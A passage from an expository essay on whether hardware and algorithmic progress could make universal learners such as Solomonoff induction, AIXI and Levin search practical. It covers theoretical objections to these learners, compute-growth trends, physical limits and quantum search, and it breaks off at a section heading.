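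This seems to conflict with Genewein and colleagues' statement that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are sure to improve with more computing. The two are compatible if "approximate" refers to how much reward an agent can expect, under a fixed lifetime or the revised definition. No agent can score higher than AIXI, so an approximation always approaches it from below, and it can get within any margin without copying AIXI's choice in every tie. AIXItl is an example, because raising its limits can only raise the rating it guarantees. The limit-computable version has a weaker guarantee. It will eventually be nearly optimal, but its performance might drop along the way, and nobody can say when it will get there.

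*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that ordinary computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. The proof uses a lookup table that lists AIXI's actions for the first k steps, after which the agent can do anything. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight. But with 16 possible perceptions per step, the table would need more than 10^550 entries, and someone would have to know AIXI's choices to fill it in. The proof therefore shows that a program that scores almost as well as AIXI exists, but it offers no way to find one.

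More computing improves brute-force approximations of AIXI, but slowly. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the resources needed for each equal gain in intelligence grow very rapidly.

### What every computable version loses

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against the idea of a universal formal method for learning from experience. Sterkenburg applies a simple version of it to Solomonoff's method. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding whichever bit it gives the lower probability. The predictor never gives the true next bit more than a 50% chance, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per step.

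A sequence that always takes the bit a computable predictor considers less likely is itself computable, because a program can run the predictor's code and output that bit. Solomonoff's method would therefore lose only a fixed amount on the sequence, however long it went on. Leike and Hutter apply the same idea to agents. Their environment runs a copy of the agent's program and gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives it the full reward forever.

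Every computable approximation therefore loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, that it would succeed on every computable source. Stopping the calculation at a well-chosen moment doesn't avoid this. If a program chooses the moment, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could choose the moment, a computer can't carry out the procedure.

The best reply is that the hostile sequence is slow to produce. Its program has to run the predictor at every step, so it always takes longer than the predictor does. If the processes that generate real data have limited computing time, a computable predictor can cover all of them. For example, it could fix a time limit, list all programs in order, and add one more to its candidates at each step. It would discard any candidate that had got a bit wrong or exceeded the limit, and predict using the first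 one left. On any sequence whose program keeps within the limit, it would eventually stop making mistakes. The speed prior relies on a similar assumption about the world. Faster hardware allows a higher limit, so the predictor can cover more sources. It still can't cover all computable sources, but that may not matter much if the processes that generate real data don't run a copy of the predictor and contradict its predictions.

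Legg used a similar construction in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) to show that powerful computable predictors must be complex. If a predictor's shortest program has K bits, then the sequence built to defeat it has a program of about K bits plus a small constant. So a predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long. Legg showed that such predictors exist for every length, but that beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

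Solomonoff's formula fits on one line, but Legg's result shows that no equally short program can do the same job. A short program is enough, however, for the time-limited predictor described above, because it doesn't have to predict sequences that are slow to compute. And nobody has to write a million-bit predictor by hand, since a learner can become complex by absorbing data. Faster hardware reduces the time needed to train and run long predictors, but it doesn't change the minimum length that Legg's result requires.

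Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal gives researchers any guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of reference computer and limits, so the claim that the field is getting closer to the ideal would be true whatever researchers did. As advice, "approximate Solomonoff" amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether that requires so much mathematics. He thinks researchers would do better to work out which assumptions their learning methods make and where those assumptions hold. If uncomputability is no obstacle, a weighted average of all computable sources would predict those sources as reliably as Solomonoff's method in the long run, and it is simpler to define.

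A defender can answer that approximations can be ordered once the reference computer is fixed, and Sterkenburg agrees that larger computing limits bring them closer to the definition. But a programmer still can't use this order to tell which of two practical approximations will predict better in the near term.

### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the language, so the choice of reference machine affects every weight in Solomonoff's prior. Mathematicians usually call this harmless, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, switching computers lengthens a program by at most 10,000 bits. So a predictor of a fixed, noiseless sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

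A result that holds only in the limit may not help someone with a short sequence. Sterkenburg points out that two versions of Solomonoff's prior can assign the same finite sequence probabilities that differ by any ratio, depending on the reference machines. The problem is worse for agents, because an agent that starts with bad beliefs may never take the action that would correct them.

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable behaviour, such as sitting still. It combines an ordinary universal mixture with a trap environment that behaves exactly like that mixture as long as the agent sits still, but gives zero reward forever once the agent moves. The trap has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has a weight of ε/2. This is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

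If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that it is in the trap. Both hypotheses predict the same perceptions while it sits still, so it stays 99% sure. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, moving is worth at most 0.0099. Even with unlimited computing power and correct calculations, the agent will therefore sit still for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

Another example uses a machine that reads the first m bits of every program as a key for scrambling the agent's first m actions. All keys are equally likely, so these actions don't affect what the agent expects to perceive. If the agent's lifetime is m steps, every behaviour is optimal.

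These results undermine the case that AIXI is the best possible agent. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score when the score uses an ordinary universal prior. An agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest score if the universal machine used for scoring is chosen to favor it. Hutter's proof that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some is also weak support, because Leike and Hutter proved the same of every policy. For any policy, however bad, there are environments that reward it and punish the alternatives.

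One reply is that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the scrambling machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer, but researchers have no accepted definition of a natural machine that would rule out the bad ones. Another reply is to make the agent explore more than it would by following its prior, so that it eventually moves and discovers that nothing terrible happens. This works only if the trap is imaginary, because exploring a real trap is fatal, and the agent cannot work out in advance which kind it faces, however long it thinks.

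Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor or agent on it. The data would then largely take the place of the theory's choice of machine. That seems the most useful reply, although someone still has to choose the data.

Faster hardware doesn't answer this objection, because the theorems are about an agent that already has unlimited computing. Defenders also can't rely on different versions agreeing in the long run. Sterkenburg reports the philosopher Sven Neth's point that the uncomputable predictors will agree, but their computable approximations may not. So even as a statement of the problem, AIXI is incomplete until someone chooses a prior and can justify the choice.

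### Does unlimited computing assume the problem away?

The AI researcher Pei Wang objects to the whole approach because he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. On his account, an intelligent system has finite processing power, must respond in real time and must accept tasks that its designers did not foresee. A machine that can run every program never has to decide which ideas to pursue, what to forget or when to stop thinking. Wang considers such decisions a large part of intelligence, so in his view AIXI solves a different problem.

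Chess lends this some support. A full search doesn't need a rough score of a position, and programmers took decades to work out a good one. But AIXI does have insufficient knowledge, because it starts out ignorant of its environment. Only its resources are unlimited, and theorists can limit those. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent by whether it runs the best possible program for its machine. A real computer could fully meet this ideal, though finding the best program may take far more computing than running it. AIXItl has a similar difficulty with its enormous set-up phase.

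Faster hardware would make resources less scarce, but it wouldn't remove Wang's condition, because any finite machine can receive more tasks than it has time for. His argument is therefore a reason to study how systems use limited computing, whatever the amount.

AIXI also has trouble with a world that contains AIXI. It considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses includes an exact copy of it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and point to work from 2025 that extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about other universal agents. A version of the problem remains when computing time is limited. AIXItl takes far longer to make each decision than any of its candidate programs is allowed to run, so no candidate has time to simulate a full copy of it step by step. Using a faster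 computer to raise the time limit t would not help, because the time needed to simulate the copy would grow in the same proportion.

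## How fast is computing getting cheaper, and how much of that is better hardware?

Effective compute is the amount of computing available multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It grows when chips improve, when people spend more on chips, and when methods need less computing for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate that in a typical year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows by a factor of about 2.5, and methods become about 3 times more efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years.

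On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for about a sixth of the growth, spending for nearly two-fifths, and algorithms for the rest.

Better hardware is also the only one of the three that helps every learner without anyone having to spend more. Faster chips speed up any program, including Levin search. But researchers have measured the algorithmic gains on neural networks, and a better method for training a language model doesn't reduce the number of steps Levin search takes. The hardware figure of 1.5 is therefore the most relevant one for judging when a universal learner might become affordable, unless somebody improves the universal learners themselves.

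### Computing per dollar

The newest figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The institute calculated how much computing power buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, using data on 24 chips weighted by sales. After inflation, computing power per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This is close to the factor of 1.5 a year that Genewein and colleagues give as the rate over six decades.

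Price-performance improves in jumps. Until mid-2024, most of the money went to the H100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $30,000 in 2023, and price-performance grew by only 6% a year. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and it began roughly doubling each year. Three years is therefore a short period for estimating a trend, but a longer comparison gives almost the same result. A Blackwell chip called the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. It is therefore about 37 times as cost-effective, which is an improvement of 1.5 times a year over nine years.

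A chip's price includes the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google pays roughly what its own chips cost to produce, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computing cheaper without any change in the technology, and a shortage could make it more expensive.

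These figures also leave out some of what users pay. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts a longer series of Epoch AI's data, notes that the prices exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Both datasets also use peak speeds from manufacturers' specification sheets, but actual speed depends on the task, the software and how quickly data can reach the chip.

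Some of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones because they need less circuitry and memory. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit arithmetic rises by 36% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats and from circuits built to multiply tables of numbers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement to shorter formats. Epoch AI's price-performance figures correct for this by counting a 16-bit operation as two 8-bit ones. Neural networks work well with less precise arithmetic, but a program that needs exact answers may not benefit.

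### Spending

Recent data suggest that spending is growing more slowly than 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending therefore tripled in 2024 and grew by 63% in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that total capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and approached half a trillion dollars in 2025. The market research firm IDC (2026), which counts AI infrastructure more broadly than chips, reports $318 billion for 2025, about double the 2024 figure.

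Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a figure of 2.5, but for yearly growth in the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter. That already includes the improvement in the chips, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count better hardware twice. Dividing it by 1.49 leaves growth in spending of about 1.7 times a year, in line with the data above. Genewein and colleagues intend their figure as the average growth in spending over the last decade, and it may well be. Replacing it with 1.7 lowers their total from about 11 to a little under 8.

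The computing used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the overall supply of chips. According to the same dashboard, the computing used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories can increase their computing faster than the total supply grows for now because they use only part of the world's AI computing. Once they use most of it, their computing can grow only as fast as the total.

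Spending is also the factor with the clearest limit. If chip spending grew 2.5-fold each year from its 2025 level, it would reach about $48 trillion in 2031, roughly two-fifths of the world economy's current annual output. With 1.7-fold growth each year, it would reach nearly $5 trillion.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The basic method is to choose a level of performance and measure how much computing it takes to reach it in different years. The best-known early example used AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 1/44 of the training computation, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The computing needed for a given performance halved about every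 eight months, an improvement of nearly 3 times a year. Many later estimates are based on that rate.

It is hard to follow one test for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They fitted a single number to each model for its capability and a single number to each test for its difficulty, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that capability C depends on training computation F like this:

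C = k·ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computing, and b is the quality of its training recipe, including its data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that Meta trained at several sizes with one recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much computing raises C by about 0.39. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's improvement with the older recipe, someone would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much computing. The estimate for algorithmic progress is therefore about 6 times a year, twice the figure Genewein and colleagues used.

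The estimates are very uncertain. Among Meta's model families, LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4 a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. LLaMA 3.1 seems to gain less from extra computing, so under the formula, better recipes account for more of the overall progress. Each family has only four models. Across the families, the plausible range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

A simpler approach is to compare how much computing was used to train pairs of models with similar capability. This can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million times a year. The example comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Ho reviews the estimates, including his own, and finds that they range from about 1.1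 to 300 times a year with error bars included. Parker Whitfill had pointed out a flaw in the 2024 study, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most computing also had the best methods, for instance, the true growth could be much slower than the study found.

Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Companies publish little about how much computing these stages use, so the guess depends heavily on judgment.

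Prices provide a partly independent check. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of test performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This includes the effects of cheaper chips and price competition as well as better algorithms. Counting only models that anyone can download, where competition should keep profits low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices left a factor of about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and a guess of about a factor of 4 a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The similarity of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price study covers the cost of using a model and the Epoch AI figure covers the cost of training one.

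### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly few inventions that could explain an improvement of several times a year. They trained small language models, removed one modern feature at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the changes they tested improved on an older design by 7.9 times, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous estimates for features they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

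They think that most of the missing improvement appears only in large models. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time. The newer one, the transformer, was introduced in 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. It processes all the pieces of a training text at once. In Ho's reading of their results, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at a budget of 10^15 FLOPs and 26 times less at a budget of 3 × 10^16. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grew about fourfold with 30 times more computing, although neither design had changed.

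Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. They attributed a further 3.7-fold gain to a change in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text, and only a 2.6-fold gain to all the other changes they included. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of it when measured logarithmically. For someone training a small model with 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold. Hardware that doubles its performance every two years improves 32-fold in a decade.

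The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOPs, so the conclusion about budgets around 100,000 times larger is a long extrapolation. The researchers also note that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But their results fit the otherwise puzzling fact that language model designs have changed rather little since 2019.

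Their argument also shows that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers of the latest type, which are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. There is no progress relative to ordinary transformers because the gain is constant, but the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because LSTMs fall further behind at each new scale.

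Another part of the improvement comes from better training data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued this, though he also saw signs that changes to the models and training methods were starting to matter more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested it by combining typical model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with typical public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOPs, newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. With both, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the usual estimate of 3.

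Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many changes to the training recipe keep very large training runs from failing, so a small experiment can't show their value. Small models may also benefit more from clean data than large ones, which have enough capacity to tolerate some bad data. They tested the models mostly on multiple-choice questions in English, and a programming test would probably have favoured other data.

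Some gains from data also depend on computing that people usually don't count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training computation, but that 3% doesn't include training the larger model.

### Why hardware and algorithms are hard to separate

If the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, cheaper chips and larger budgets cause some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. The yearly factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 would then not be independent, and if spending stopped growing, the algorithmic factor of 3 would probably shrink too. Scale also affects which ideas developers discover, because they can't tell whether an idea works in a large model without training one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some useful ideas might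 make small models worse.

Gains from better algorithms also depend on the hardware. Transformers suit current chips because they let the chips process all parts of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM must finish each step before starting the next. On a machine that could do only one operation at a time, transformers would lose part of their practical advantage. Similarly, 8-bit arithmetic needs both chips that support it and training methods that tolerate the rounding errors. FlashAttention organises the transformer's calculations so that less data moves in and out of memory. This saves time and energy without reducing the number of FLOPs, so a measure based on FLOPs doesn't capture the improvement.

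The tenfold figure therefore describes what happened when chips, budgets and methods all improved together, and is a much less reliable guide to the effect of improving only one of them.

### How long a thousandfold gain takes

At a growth rate of g times a year, a gain of N times takes ln N / ln g years. Small differences in g therefore change the waiting time a great deal:

| Yearly growth | What it includes | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
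|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36× | Hardware, low end of Epoch AI's interval | 22 years | 45 years |
| 1.5× | Hardware, central estimate | 17 years | 34 years |
| 1.66× | Hardware, high end of the interval | 14 years | 27 years |
| 2.4× | Hardware at 1.5×, algorithms at Patel and Han's 1.57× | 8 years | 16 years |
| 4.5× | Hardware at 1.5×, algorithms at 3× | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 10× | Hardware, algorithms and growing budgets | 3 years | 6 years |

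A buyer with a fixed budget can't use the last row. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fell by 4 times a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the method's algorithm isn't improving, only better hardware lowers the cost, and the same job would still cost about $17 million after ten years.

### Memory, power and construction

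AI chips need several components, and the scarcest one limits how much computing power can be produced. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and in the advanced packaging that joins the two. The logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, were not in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

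Memory also limits how much of a chip's speed programs can use. The arithmetic units are idle while they wait for data from memory, or while thousands of chips exchange results. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data can take longer than calculating. Doubling a chip's peak speed without making its memory faster may then barely shorten the job.

According to Epoch AI, the power needed to train the largest models doubles every year. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for around a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion should have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Companies can build several sites at once, so construction time slows growth but doesn't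 set a fixed limit on it. However, each further doubling needs as much new power as all the earlier ones combined.

If the power supply stopped growing, computing could increase only as fast as chips became more efficient. Rahman puts that improvement at 40% a year (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*), so efficiency doubles about every two years.

### Physical limits

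Present chips can't keep improving at that rate indefinitely. They use a technology called CMOS, in which a transistor switches when charge flows onto or off it. Switching uses energy, as does sending signals along the wires between transistors, and some current leaks even when nothing is switching. In 2023 Ho and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the minimum for each and concluded that CMOS chips could become roughly 200 times more efficient than they were then. At 40% a year, this would take about 16 years. If the estimate is right, CMOS would run out of efficiency gains well before the end of the 34 years needed for a millionfold gain in price-performance. Chips could still get cheaper to manufacture, but electricity would become a larger part of the cost of computing.

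Current hardware is much further from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. At room temperature, that is enough energy to erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. But an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers has a few thousand logic gates, each of which discards about a bit, so such circuits could become more efficient by a factor of roughly 100,000 before reaching the limit.

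There is also a limit on speed. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and a system with more energy can change faster. In 1962 the physicist Hans Bremermann combined this with Einstein's E = mc² to estimate the most that a computer of mass m could process:

mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram

where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. All of Colossus 2, at 16 bits per operation, processes around 2 × 10^22 bits per second. The bound is so generous because it counts all the energy locked up in the computer's mass, which no real computer could use for calculation.

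An ordinary computer would need too much power to come anywhere near Bremermann's limit. If a one-kilogram machine ran at that limit and erased each bit it processed, Landauer's principle would require about 4 × 10^29 watts at room temperature, roughly a thousand times the output of the Sun.

### Specialised, analogue and reversible hardware

Most of the hardware that trains neural networks is already specialised. Meta's MTIA chip, built for the company's own AI work, reaches up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule. This is 1.5 times the H100's figure, a gain equal to about one year's normal progress in efficiency. Both are peak figures for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what the chips were designed to do. A search that runs millions of different short programs would leave most of the multiplication circuits idle.

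Analogue chips store each number as a physical quantity, such as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The chip can multiply and add this way inside its memory, without moving the stored numbers to a processor. In 2023, IBM researchers reported that a chip with 35 million such cells sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on speech-recognition networks. This is about nine times the H100's peak, but the analogue operations are much less precise, so the real advantage is smaller. The largest network tested had 45 million weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and needed five chips, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Noise in the cells also causes errors, and the chip has to convert its results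 back into digital form.

Reversible computers would avoid Landauer's minimum by never erasing anything. Each step would keep enough information to be undone, so the machine could recover most of the energy it used. The closest working devices are small. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described a 4-bit superconducting processor with around 20,000 switches, compared with about 200 billion transistors in a Blackwell chip. Each switching operation uses about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules, less than half of Landauer's minimum at room temperature. The processor runs at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where the minimum is some 70 times lower, so it still uses more than the minimum for its temperature. Refrigeration takes hundreds of times more energy than the chip itself.

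Circuits of this type lose less energy the more slowly they switch. A reversible computer that ran at a tenth of the speed would need ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. It could lower the electricity bill considerably and still cost more per calculation, unless chips became much cheaper.

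## How much does faster hardware help a search through all programs?

Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so a computer that is twice as fast can search programs only one bit longer in the same time. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.7, years. After a century at that rate, computing would be about 4 × 10^17 times cheaper, and the longest program a search could reach on a fixed budget would be 58 bits longer. That is a little over 7 bytes, which is seven characters of ordinary text or about ten instructions in a more compact language with 50 instructions.

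The exact rate of hardware progress makes little difference. Over a century, it adds 44 bits to the length of program the search can reach at the low end of Epoch AI's interval (a 1.36-fold improvement per year) and 73 bits at the high end (1.66-fold). Spending ten times as much money adds 3.3 bits.

Current hardware can also search only short programs. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion steps a second gets through about 3 × 10^25 steps in a year, enough to run every 84-bit program for one step. A program can't do much in one step, though, and if each one gets a million steps, the search covers only programs of 64 bits, or eight characters. Levin search also divides its time among programs of other lengths, which can reduce the length it reaches by up to two more bits. But the search ends sooner if many programs solve the task. A thousand equally long solutions scattered among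 the candidates help about as much as making a single solution 10 bits shorter.

### The same speed-up for other methods

A speed-up multiplies the input that a linear or cubic method can handle, but it only adds to the length that an exhaustive search can reach:

| Speed-up | Time needed at 1.5× a year | Linear method | Cubic method | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 17 years | 1,000 times the input | 10 times the input | 10 more bits |
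| A millionfold | 34 years | 1,000,000 times the input | 100 times the input | 20 more bits |
| 4 × 10^17-fold | 100 years | 4 × 10^17 times the input | 740,000 times the input | 58 more bits |

A thousandfold speed-up lets someone who could search a list of a million names search a billion, and someone who could multiply 1,000-by-1,000 tables multiply 10,000-by-10,000 ones. Someone who could find a 40-bit program can now find a 50-bit one. The relative gain shrinks as programs get longer, since ten bits are a quarter of a 40-bit program but only 1% of a 1,000-bit one.

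AIXItl has to repeat its exponentially long search at every decision. With 100-bit programs, a supercomputer would need 40,000 years per decision. Cutting that to one second would require hardware to double in speed 40 times, which would take 69 years. Each extra character of program length would add nearly 14 years to the wait.

Hardware can't improve for long enough to bring a 1,000-bit program within reach of the search. Because the right program has some fixed length, steady progress would reach it eventually if it continued, but for a program of 1,000 bits that would take more than 1,500 years, even if each candidate ran for only one step.

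### One kilogram of matter

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd found that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram, this comes to 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure, which would let a search cover programs 2 bits longer in the same time. Dividing the work among more circuits doesn't raise this limit, because each circuit then has less energy and runs more slowly.

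Lloyd's figure, rounded up to 10^51 operations a second, comes to about 3.2 × 10^58 operations in a year. There are 2^194, or about 2.5 × 10^58, programs of 194 bits, so the computer could test all of them at one operation each. With the unrounded figure, it could test all programs of 193 bits. Both lengths are about 24 characters.

The calculation makes extremely generous assumptions. It assumes that the computer can use all the energy in its mass, as Bremermann's limit does, that it needs no error correction, and that it reads, runs and checks each program in a single operation. Lloyd points out that a real laptop uses billions of electrons to store one bit. If each program needed a million operations, the limit on program length would fall to 174 bits.

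A bigger computer doesn't help much. One with the mass of the Sun, running at the same limit for the age of the universe, could search programs up to about 328 bits, or 41 characters, long. A language designed for short programs could fit more into 328 bits than ordinary text does, but the search still couldn't reach a learner that needed even 400 bits.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer could halve the exponent in the search time. Lov Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, runs a test about √N times to find the one candidate out of N that passes it. Searching the 2^l programs of l bits would therefore take about 2^(l/2) tests, and the longest program within reach would be up to twice as long.

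Grover's quantum search algorithm starts with a combination of all the candidates, each with a number called an amplitude. The chance that a measurement will return a particular candidate is the square of its amplitude. With N candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/√N. Each round applies the test to the whole combination and, early on, raises the right candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N. After about 0.79·√N rounds, that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly return the right candidate. For 40-bit programs this takes about 820,000 rounds, whereas an ordinary search needs 550 billion trials on average.

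*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites a 1999 proof by Christof Zalka that no quantum algorithm can do better than Grover's method on unstructured search. The survey *Quantum Computing* describes Grover's method as a last resort for any problem where solutions are hard to find but easy to test. Levin search can handle the same problems.

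The gain is smaller if the candidate programs take long to run, because the quantum computer has to run them in every round. Suppose a quantum computer could perform a million reliable steps a second. If each program took one step, it could search all 90-bit programs in a year, while the supercomputer could search all 84-bit programs. If each program took a million steps, the quantum computer could reach only 50 bits, and the supercomputer 64. The longer running time reduces the length a quantum search can reach by 40 bits, twice the reduction for an ordinary search.

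Quantum search also benefits less from extra machines. If a thousand quantum computers each search a thousandth of the candidates, they finish only about 32 times sooner, because each still needs time proportional to the square root of its share. Doubling the number of quantum computers therefore adds only one bit, compared with two for doubling the speed of one. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running Grover's algorithm for a year with one operation per round, would reach only about 389 bits.

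### Problems with structure

Zalka's limit applies when a failed candidate reveals nothing about the others. Many real problems have more structure. Genewein and colleagues note that the limits from complexity theory often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well with far less computation.

A dispute from October 2026 shows how much this can help. In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to set n on-off switches so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Researchers had found faster methods than trying all 2^n settings, but all of them still took exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which held that no method could avoid this. OpenAI and Anthropic later each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer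 Science Theory* reported that the companies published computer-checkable versions of the proofs. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review.

If the proofs hold, the improvement is real but tiny at any practical size. Anthropic's method replaces the exponent n with one proportional to n·log log n / √(log n). Ignoring the constant factor, this reduces the exponent by 3% for a million switches. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The estimate counts only the main terms of the running time.

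In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as false but think a weaker one from 1990 remains plausible. The weaker hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.9). An algorithm that fast would cut the exponent for 1,000 switches to about 500, a gain similar to Grover's.

The new methods also don't transfer well to program search. A programmer could write "some 100-bit program prints the right answer within a million steps" as a 3-SAT problem, but the translation would need more than a million switches, because it has to represent every step of the computation. Trying all 2^100 programs directly would be much faster than solving that 3-SAT problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for network problems where the solution has to be connected. The natural translation increases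 the number of switches from n to about n·log n, which cancels the claimed gain.

### The exchange rate between knowledge and speed

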